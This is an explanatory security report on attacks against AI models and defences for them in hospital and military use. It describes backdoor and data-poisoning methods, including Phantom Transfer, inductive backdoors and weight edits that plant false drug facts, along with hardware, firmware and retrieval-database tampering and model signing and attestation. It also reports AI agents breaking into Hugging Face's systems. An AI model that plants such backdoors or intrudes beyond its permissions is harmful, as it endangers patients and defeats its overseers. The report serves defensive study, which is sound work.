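*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced another way to screen training data, using the model's internal representations. A model may label a clean X-ray "normal" because the lungs look healthy, and a poisoned one "normal" because it has a mark in the corner. Its internal representations of the two images should differ even though the label is the same.

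For each label, the program reduces each image's representation to a few numbers. It then divides the images into two groups using k-means. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

K-means always produces two groups, even when every image is clean (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021). The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding which groups are suspicious, such as flagging a group only if it is much smaller than the other. According to the same paper, the groups are hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

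### Both screens on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined the two screens and tested them on 4,708 small chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or healthy lungs. Tamang added a trigger, a bright square in one corner, to some of the pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them "normal". Tamang ran the same test on CIFAR-10 for comparison and repeated every test five times.

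The combined score gives equal weight to the image's spectral rank among images with the same label and to the clustering result, which is 1 if clustering flags the image and 0 if not. In the table, the poisoned share of the label comes from Tamang's formula, and the other figures are averages over the five runs.

| Images | Poisoned share of all data | Poisoned share of the label | Spectral ROC-AUC | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Combined ROC-AUC |
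|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays the combination was almost perfect. The spectral score's apparent decline as poisoning increases is mostly an effect of the ranking. Tamang ranks images only within their own label, so the highest-scoring clean pneumonia X-rays look as suspicious as the poisoned "normal" ones. Even a screen that ranked every poisoned image above every clean image with the same label would have scored about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90.

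In the last row, both screens failed to detect a working backdoor, which succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images. Tamang's clustering rule flags a group only if it contains at most 35% of the label's images, and here half of them were poisoned. Tamang considers this a plausible reason that clustering failed but does not explain why the spectral screen did. The formula may explain it. If half the images lie at 0 and half at 10, the average is 5 and every image scores 25, so the scores cannot separate poisoned images from clean ones. Both screens rely on the poisoned images being a minority of their label.

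Requiring both screens to flag an image can also let poisoned images through. In one X-ray run, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, but both screens flagged only 145. The spectral screen flagged only the top tenth of images under each label, and the "normal" label had 1,449 images, so it could flag at most about 145 of them.

The clustering screen flagged no images in the clean X-ray data, but in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data it flagged about 3% of the photographs, more than 1,400 each time. The cause of this variation in false alarms is unknown.

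The X-ray result is encouraging but comes from an easy test. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, the trigger was conspicuous, and the attacker did not try to evade the screens. The lowest poisoning rate tested, 1%, is 40 times the rate of 250 images in a million. The screens also need the full training set and access to the model's internal layers, so usually only the supplier can run them, not the hospital that buys the model.

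### Training across hospitals that cannot share records

In federated learning, the central server receives updates to the model's weights but never the images, so each hospital has to check its own data. Signing the updates can keep outsiders from submitting false ones, but it doesn't help if a participating hospital's data is poisoned.

The server can still limit the influence of any one hospital. Suppose nine hospitals propose to change a certain weight by 0.10, while a tenth proposes −5. The mean is

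(9 × 0.10 − 5) / 10 = −0.41

so one hospital has reversed the direction of the change. The median, the middle value when the updates are in order, is still 0.10. A server that uses the median for every weight can ignore a few extreme values, however large they are.

The median fails when attackers control half the hospitals or more. If five of the ten send −5, the two middle values are −5 and 0.10, so the median is −2.45. If six do, the median is −5. One intruder might gain control of that many by compromising a software supplier that serves several of the hospitals.

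A smaller group of attackers can still shift the result if the honest updates vary. Suppose seven honest hospitals send 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. The median is 0.10. If three attackers each send 0.03, the median of all ten falls to 0.07. None of the false values looks extreme, and the attackers can repeat this in every round of training.

Taking the median can also discard useful knowledge. If only one hospital treats a rare lung disease, it may be the only one to propose changes to certain weights. The median change to those weights will then be close to zero, so the model may not learn about the disease, just as it would not learn a backdoor proposed by a single hospital.

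Privacy protection makes this kind of checking harder. The agencies recommend secure multi-party computation, which lets participants calculate a joint result without revealing what each contributed. If the server receives only the sum of the updates, it can calculate the mean but not the median. Cryptographic methods can also compute a median, but they need considerably more computing power.

### Signed data can still be false

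A signature shows who approved the data but does not prove that the data are true, so a radiologist with a grudge can sign false labels. The certificates that the agencies recommend cover only known problems. Signed records make it harder to change data secretly and easier to trace the damage, but developers still need a way to find false examples.

If there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this offers little protection against a simple backdoor.

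Filtering has to be extremely accurate to work at the scale of the largest language models. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could succeed against a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights by poisoning about 0.0003% of its training text, even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poisoned text. They assume that the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same in a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

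### Phantom Transfer and inductive backdoors

Some poisoned data contain nothing that a filter would flag as harmful. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short answers to ordinary questions under a hidden instruction to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a question about converting 15°C to Fahrenheit. Yet other models fine-tuned on these answers, including models from different companies, came to favour the subject.

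The team tried 11 defences that act on the data. For some of these, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, named the subject when asked for its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
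| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Filtering by a language model that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting of every answer by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Filtering by a classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Only the classifier stopped the attack, and only for one of the four subjects. It was trained on samples of the poison, which real defenders would not normally have. The team also built a version of the attack in which the preference grew stronger when a trigger was present. This version survived both the informed filter and the rewriting.

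However, this was not a fair test of the two statistical screens, because all the training examples were poisoned and there was no clean majority to compare them with. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas Tran's method depends on the trained model's response to the trigger. The failures of the informed filter and the rewriting are stronger evidence, because neither defence needs a clean majority.

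The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data, and its strength depended on the poisoned share. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken it, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. The main danger is a supplier who writes much of a fine-tuning set, rather than an outsider who plants a few hundred documents. The experiments changed the models' preferences, not their medical advice, and the team did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned examples.

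An inductive backdoor also relies on examples that can look harmless individually. The model generalises from them and infers a trigger or behaviour that never appears directly in the training data. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from Betley and colleagues, who introduced inductive backdoors in 2025. One contained facts about Hitler that led a model to adopt his persona, and the other concerned Israeli dishes. A filter based on word frequencies caught all the poisoned examples in the first dataset but none in the second. A language model given information about the attacks caught all of them in both datasets, with almost no false alarms.

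Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for detecting either Phantom Transfer or inductive backdoors. This now seems too pessimistic for inductive backdoors, although the team behind the successful filter knew what to look for and tested only two datasets. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim would probably do worse.

Records of origin are more useful against such attacks than one might expect from the filtering results. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of artificial training text. A developer could then limit how much text comes from any one source and remove all text from a source that later proves untrustworthy, though the records would not reveal which text was poisoned. These records matter most for medical and military assistants that learn from text written by other models. An X-ray classifier trained on original scans,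 with labels from several known radiologists, is much less exposed to such attacks.

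## How a finished model is altered: weights, files, memory and instructions

Screening the training data does not protect a model from changes made after training. An intruder can still alter the finished model, the machine that runs it or the text it receives as input. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Route | Access an attacker needs | What it can achieve | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
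| Fine-tuning or editing weights | Permission to write to the weights file, or to the site users download it from | False facts, backdoors, weaker safeguards | The file differs from the approved copy |
| Replacing the whole model | The same | Whatever the substitute learned to do | The same, and often different answers to ordinary questions |
| Harmful code in a model file | A way to supply the file | Control of the computer that opens it | The code itself; unexpected programs or network traffic |
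| Altered architecture | Permission to change the model's code or design | A backdoor that retraining may not remove | An extra operation in the design |
| Memory faults | Permission to run programs on the same graphics processor | Collapse of accuracy; sometimes control of the computer | Error counts and crashes, but no change to the file |
| Altered firmware | Access to the server's management hardware | Changes to the weights while the model runs | Changed firmware, but no change to the file |
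| Altered instructions | Permission to edit the settings | A different task or different limits | The changed text |
| Corrupted reference database | Permission to add entries | False answers on the affected subjects | The false entry and any record of who added it |

### Planting a false fact by editing weights

Anyone who can write to the weights file can fine-tune the model on false examples and save the result. A more precise method changes one fact and almost nothing else. Han, Nebelung and colleagues tested this method on several freely available language models in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024).

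The layers of a language model pass lists of numbers to one another, and certain matrices (tables of weights) work rather like a lookup table. Given a list k that represents insulin, a matrix W returns a list Wk that carries what the model has learned about insulin, such as its use against high blood sugar. The attacker finds a different list, v, that would make the model call insulin a treatment for low blood sugar, and then changes the matrix. In simplified form, the change is

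W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix returns v when it receives k. For any other list x, the output changes in proportion to kᵀx, which measures how much x overlaps with k. The list for an unrelated drug overlaps very little with k, so the model's answers about that drug barely change.

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical facts by editing them into a model through one matrix, which held about 1.1% of its weights. The edited models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when the team reworded the sentence. One model was edited to state that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, and it repeated the claim in several contexts. The edits did not change perplexity on ordinary text.

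The edits had less effect on examination questions. The team wrote false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing examination and used them to alter Llama-3 8B, a free model from Meta. The altered model's answers differed from the original's on only 36% of the questions, and some of those differences may not have been the errors the team intended. A planted fact therefore doesn't always carry over to a clinical question that depends on it. The method also weakened safeguards, raising the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 2% to 58%.

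These models are now old, but newer designs may need even smaller changes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes BadEngram, an attack that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training. In a controlled experiment, the researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing this memory, which altered about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Han's team planted facts rather than a backdoor, so comparing the two percentages does not directly measure progress. But both are so small that defenders cannot assume an attacker will have to change much of a model.

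### Which weight changes are easy to detect

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lower priority than data poisoning because they consider such changes fairly easy to detect. For example, pruning sets many weights to zero, which an inspector can see. Adding random noise sharply raises the model's loss (its measured error), which developers can notice because they routinely save copies of a model during training and record the loss of each one.

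They are right about both examples, but neither resembles the edits that Han and colleagues made. Those edits added no conspicuous zeros and left perplexity unchanged. Because perplexity is calculated from the loss, a developer watching the loss would not have noticed them.

The argument also assumes that the defender has the earlier copies. A hospital that buys a finished model usually has one file and no record of its loss during training. If it also has an approved copy, it can compare the two files and detect even a single changed weight. This comparison is less useful if a supplier has legitimately altered the model. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer rounds nearly every weight, and a malicious edit can go unnoticed among the rounding differences unless the hospital can repeat the compression from the approved original. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA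 warn that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance intact, so a model needs new safety tests even after a legitimate change.

Comparing files is also no help against memory faults or altered firmware, which leave the saved file unchanged.

### Replacing the model and hiding code in its file

An attacker can replace the whole model without knowing how to edit weights, by training or buying a substitute and putting it where the approved model should be. Banerjee and Aarne do consider this a serious threat. A substitute can be cheap to make. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a free model from Alibaba. When the backdoor was triggered inside a programming tool, the model leaked a project's passwords and access keys.

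Many users would struggle to notice a substitution. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million of them, and uploaders can falsify the documentation. Cisco's toolkit tests whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their designs and, if the result is unclear, looks for patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning. This could expose an unrelated model under a trusted name, but not a backdoored copy of the approved model, because the copy has the same origin.

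Opening a model file can be dangerous. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain both the weights and instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add commands that copy patient records or open a remote connection. These commands may leave the weights unchanged, so tests of the model's behaviour don't detect the attack. Scanners look for suspicious commands but can miss disguised ones. A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the weights and their labels without any instructions to run.

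### Backdoors in the architecture and the chip

A model's architecture specifies which calculations it performs and in what order. An architectural backdoor adds a calculation that responds to the trigger, for example by detecting a bright square in the corner of an image and raising the score for "no nodule". An ordinary backdoor is hidden in the weights instead. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, lists architectural backdoors separately from manipulated weights.

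Retraining on clean data may not remove such a backdoor, because training changes the weights but leaves the added calculation in place. A reviewer who compares the model's operations with the published design should see an extra branch, though an attacker can build that branch from the same multiplications and additions as the rest of the network. If the supplier does not publish the design, the buyer cannot make this comparison.

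A backdoor can also extend into the hardware. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor that researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida built for devices with specialised chips. They altered the weights of at most three neurons (small units in the network) so that these produced unusually high values when the trigger appeared. One hidden circuit on the chip detected these values, and a second pushed the model's output towards the attacker's choice.

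On the altered chip, the simplest version misclassified every triggered image in all four test datasets. Without the chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Two programs for detecting backdoored models found nothing because they tested the model without the chip, and it gave correct answers. Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor.

The attacker has to alter both the model and the chip, which probably limits this attack to a well-placed supplier or a state. For a drone or portable scanner with a custom chip, testing the model on an ordinary computer is not enough.

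### How one flipped bit ruins a model

Many models keep each weight in memory as 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent (e) and ten for the fraction (m). For ordinary positive values, the number is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For the weight 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and m is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

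An attacker can cause such flips with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips hold bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and reading one row very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows. The attacker needs no permission to write to the affected cells. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They used NVIDIA's A6000, a common workstation card.

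The researchers tested four of the bit flips they had found on five image-recognition models. Two flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one reduced the models' average accuracy from about 71% to below 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and made almost no difference. An attacker could not choose the exact weight, but the researchers moved the model around in memory so that the flip hit different weights, and eight attempts were enough to ruin the models.

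The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same processor as the victim and place the victim's data in vulnerable memory, and if error correction is off. Customers who share a processor in a cloud data centre may meet the first condition, while a processor that serves one hospital is much less exposed. The team found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

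Such a collapse would be obvious to users, so it would matter most where a few minutes of failure are dangerous, as in a drone or an operating theatre. The 2025 experiments on graphics processors only destroyed accuracy, but other researchers have used bit flips to plant backdoors, which would be harder to notice.

### What error-correcting memory costs and prevents

Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data. On the A6000, 16 bytes of data appear to share one byte of check bits, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look the same as a single error, in which case the circuit "corrects" a fourth bit and passes on the false data.

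Error correction stopped the attacks of 2025. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, which are small losses for a hospital or an army.

The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused over 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with about 16 for the 2025 attack. The table gives the *GPUThor* results with error correction off, from four sections of memory on each processor. The last two columns count groups of flips within 16 bytes, which error correction could not have repaired.

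| NVIDIA processor | Flipped bits per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The team then turned error correction on, which they could do only on the A6000. They caused 94 errors that the processor detected but could not correct, roughly one an hour. Each stopped every program on the processor and forced a reset. They also caused one silent error, which the processor counted as corrected although the data were wrong.

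The team used a single silent error to take over the whole computer. On some systems they could also do this with detected errors, because programs could keep using the false data for about 10 milliseconds before the processor stopped them. An intruder with that much control can change any weight in memory or on disk. In this test the attacker started as an ordinary user of a processor that nobody else shared, so reserving a processor for one organisation is not a complete defence.

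Error correction is still worth having because it repairs the single flips that ruined models in 2025, and the more advanced attack took about four days to prepare. The team found no flips on the newer processors they tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, which many data-centre processors use, though other attack patterns might still work on these processors.

A sudden rise in corrected errors suggests that one of these attacks is under way, although Lin and colleagues found that the error counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. An attacker may also be able to disable the monitoring. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports a flaw in a tool that collects error events from graphics processors. Researchers found the tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 servers, hundreds of which appeared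 vulnerable to a remote crash.

### Changing the weights through firmware

A server contains several small computers besides the main one. A baseboard management controller lets staff restart or repair the server remotely, and a data processing unit handles network traffic. Each runs its own firmware, and some of these small computers can read and change the server's memory without going through its operating system.

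The security company Eclypsium used this access to alter models while they were running. In October 2026, the company argued that every layer of hardware and firmware beneath a model gives attackers a chance to change its behaviour (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). For instance, a coding model could start choosing unsafe software components.

Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes two demonstrations on an NVIDIA platform. In one, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. The attacker generally needed network access to the management controller or the data processing unit, and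 certain security settings had to be off.

Eclypsium sells products that check hardware and firmware, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one said the method was fundamentally the same as earlier direct-memory-access attacks. The demonstrations show convincingly that such access can change a model's advice, but not how many hospital or military servers have the protective settings turned off. Neither article reports a real attack of this kind.

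Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) adds that compromised firmware can weaken or bypass the controls that run above it. The argument is sound regardless of what the company sells, because a program that checks the weights depends on the hardware to read them. Altered firmware might return the approved values to the checker while the model uses others. Attestation, the subject of the next section, is meant to address this problem.

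Small devices have similar weaknesses. Researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested seven AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models in phones, cameras and cars. According to The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk*, a malicious app could make six of them carry out operations the app itself had no permission to perform. The attacker would first need to get the app onto the device, which is harder on a locked-down medical scanner than on a phone.

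### Altered instructions and reference databases

Changing a language model's standing instructions takes the least technical skill. If a hospital tells its assistant to check every prescription for dangerous drug interactions, anyone who can edit the settings can delete that line, and the weights will still match the approved file. Yang and colleagues tested malicious prompts as well as poisoned fine-tuning, and *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, apparently an earlier account of the same work, stresses how simple both methods are. A changed instruction is also one of the easiest alterations to find, because people can compare the text with the approved version. But a hospital that lets many employees revise the instructions without approval may not know which version is correct.

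Reference databases are harder to check because they are much larger and change more often. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that answer questions about chest X-rays by consulting stored X-rays paired with their reports. One model finds stored pairs that resemble the new image and question, a second ranks them by relevance, and a third writes an answer using the highest-ranked pairs.

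The simulated attacker could not see inside the database or change any model, but could submit new entries when the database was updated. Some entries had false text and others had artificial X-rays. The most harmful paired a plausible artificial X-ray with a report that contradicted it, such as an image of diseased bone with a description of normal bone. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that the system finds.

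| Model and X-ray collection | Clean database | False text | Artificial images | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU X-ray | 58.00 | 53.73 | 59.10 | 47.08 |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 75.54 | 72.34 | 76.54 | 68.19 |

With artificial images alone, the scores rose slightly, but combined attacks lowered them by about 11 and 7 points. These results come from a setting labelled 35%, apparently the share of poisoned material, which is far more than an outsider could normally add to a hospital's database unnoticed. LLaVA-Med-1.5 was also weak before the attacks.

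An attacker with a narrower aim would probably need much less. The system consults only the few entries most similar to the question, so a single false report about a rare disease could reach the model every time a doctor asks about that disease, and it would hardly affect the average score. Zuo and colleagues recommend checking whether each image agrees with its report, which should catch the contradictory pairs but not a false report with a matching false image. A hospital can also require a named person to approve each new entry, and show doctors the entries behind every answer. If the hospital finds a false entry, it can delete it without retraining the model, but it will need a record of past answers to identify the patients affected.

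## Proving that the model running is the model approved

A hospital that tested and approved a chest X-ray model in January needs to know in June that its server is still running that model. Proving this takes several checks, and each relies on the ones before it. The supplier has to record which training run produced the weights, the hospital has to confirm that nobody changed the files in transit, and the server has to provide evidence of what it loaded.

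Suppose the supplier has finished version 4 of its X-ray model. The release has three files: the weights, a program that resizes each X-ray, and a settings file containing the score above which the tool reports a nodule.

### How the supplier records the build

When training ends, the training system writes and signs a build record containing hashes of the training data, the training program, any earlier model used as the starting point, and the finished weights. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google was adopting such records, which tie each model to the account that trained it. If an insider later overwrote the weights, their hash would no longer match the one in the record.

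Google considers a build record useful for security only if a trusted system generates it during the build, isolated from interference. If engineers could write the record afterwards, they could put anything in it. For ordinary software, Google also requires more than one person to approve each code change. It published its approach as a public framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, in which each level is stricter than the last.

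AI suppliers find the higher levels hard to reach. Training takes a long time and often includes improvised steps, and engineers can feed new data or code into a run already under way. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the results, but repeating a training run exactly is much harder and far more expensive.

During a long training run, the system regularly saves a copy of the weights so that it can resume after a failure. An attacker could alter a saved copy and then interrupt the run, so that training resumes from the altered weights. Google's signing software can sign every saved copy, but Chaudhuri and colleagues had left this off by default because the files can be huge and signing them causes delays.

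A valid build record shows that the approved build system reported making the weights from the listed inputs. Someone who stole that system's key could forge a convincing record for a model trained somewhere else. A dishonest builder who controls the system could train on one data set and record another. Requiring a second person's approval protects against one dishonest engineer, but not against a dishonest company.

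Suppliers can also keep an inventory of components, known as a software bill of materials. For the X-ray model, it would list the data sets, the starting model and the software libraries. Unlike the build record, it doesn't show how the supplier made the product. If researchers find a flaw in a training library, the supplier can use either record to look up which models to retrain, though neither stops an attack. RAND also recommends a central inventory of the models in use, which the hospital could use to find the machines running each model.

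### Signing the release

The supplier then signs the three files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains it. The signing program computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. With a common 256-bit hash, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts to make a different file that matches a given hash.

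Signing only the weights would leave the other two files unprotected. If the settings file sets the threshold for reporting a nodule at 0.5, an intruder could raise it to 0.9. The tool would then not report any nodule that scored between the two values, even though the weights had not changed. A signature on the whole list exposes both this change and an attempt to combine genuine files from two different releases.

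If someone steals the supplier's private key, they can sign any model, and the hospital's server will accept it. Sigstore, a free public signing service, reduces this risk by using short-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the service records the signature in a public log. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign a false model, but the supplier can detect this by monitoring the log.

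The hospital must also check who signed the model, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to name the expected signer. The hospital can also keep its own list of the hashes it approved after testing. If an attacker signs a different model with a stolen key, the signature will be valid but the hashes won't be on the list. Neither precaution reveals whether a dishonest builder put a backdoor in the model before signing it.

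In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at each later use, including when the model is uploaded to a public site, installed or used as the base for another model. If the supplier signs only at upload, an intruder in its internal storage could replace the weights before they are signed.

Signing is easier than it was, but figures on its use are scarce. Hugging Face already let developers sign uploads in 2024, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that few did. They thought this was probably because managing keys took work and signing slowed uploads. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the 2025 standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it. That adoption makes signatures available to more users but doesn't show how many hospitals or armies verify them.

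### Hosted models after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. This raised the question of whether the agents had altered models that other organisations download.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also checked the software packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) it distributes and found them clean. A later account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the customer content accessed as five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity challenges. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

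These findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders may have had the access to make an unauthorised package even if they didn't make one. Hugging Face's finding that nobody wrote to its databases covers only the machines it examined.

A hospital that downloaded an unsigned model has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. If the publisher had signed the model before July, the hospital could check its own copy against the signature. A hash shown on the download page would be weaker evidence, because the intruders might have replaced it along with the model.

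### Checking the model as the machine starts

The hospital's server now has the three files and the supplier's public key. Before loading the model, it verifies the signature, hashes each file and compares the results with the signed list. It should hash the copy it has already read into memory, because an intruder could swap a file on disk between the check and a second read.

An intruder who controls the operating system could also replace the program that makes this comparison with one that approves everything. Measured start-up is meant to reveal this. A small program that the server's owner cannot normally change runs first and hashes the firmware before starting it. The firmware hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the model-loading program, and that program hashes the signed list for the X-ray model. A security chip combines the hashes in a register:

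Rₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁, hₙ)

Here hₙ is the hash of the next item, H is the hash function, and R starts at a fixed value when the server restarts. Software can add a hash to the register but cannot set R to a value of its choice. Altered firmware therefore cannot remove the evidence of the change, because its hash went into the register before it ran.

Measured start-up records a change without stopping it, so a computer outside the server has to check the record. In this check, called attestation, the hospital's checking computer sends the server a new random number. The security chip signs this number together with R, using a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares R with the value it expects for the approved software and model. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder can't pass the check by resending an earlier answer.

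A drone out of radio contact cannot send its attestation. Its designers can instead encrypt the weights and set the security chip to release the decryption key only when R has the expected value. Altered firmware would then prevent the drone from loading its model, which may be dangerous if the drone restarts in flight.

Attestation partly protects the hospital against a thief who has the supplier's signing key, because a substitute model changes R. A thief who has the security chip's key is more dangerous, since they can sign the expected value on any machine, whatever it is running. Attestation does not protect against a dishonest builder, because the backdoored model is the one the hospital approved.

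### Trusted execution environments

Measured start-up doesn't stop someone who controls the server from changing the model after it loads. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. On a modern server, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the server's own operating system from accessing it. In principle, the hospital could therefore rent a server without trusting the cloud company's software.

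AMD's version, SEV-SNP, keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. A separate security processor sets up the table when the server starts. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and NVIDIA makes one for graphics processors. The X-ray model would probably run on a graphics processor, but NVIDIA's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so the hospital needs valid attestation from both processors.

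These environments are widely available. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* cites the news site Ars Technica as saying that they are used in virtually every cloud service, by defence contractors and in AI. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, the first NVIDIA graphics processor with this protection, the H100, dates from 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting such services for AI by 2024. But cloud customers usually have to choose the protected version, so its availability is little indication of how many medical or military models run inside it.

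### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least six attacks on these environments. Four require physical access to the server so that the attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the rest of the computer and can observe or interfere with the traffic. KU Leuven says the interposer its researchers built for one of these attacks, Battering RAM, costs less than €50. According to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves* (2025), Battering RAM can alter protected data, while WireTap only reads it.

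| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Brief physical access; older DDR4 memory | Read and altered data under Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical access; older DDR4 memory | Read data under Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Stole Intel attestation keys and forged attestation |
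| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's firmware and software | Read and altered memory and forged attestation on AMD |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Read and altered memory and forged attestation on AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Took over virtual machines and forged attestation on Intel TDX |

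*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) does the most damage to the chain of proof. Its interposer cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts. The attack worked because the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data in the same location always has the same encrypted form. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats. The team watched for these repetitions while an Intel processor signed a statement, and used them to work out the secret key behind the processor's attestation.

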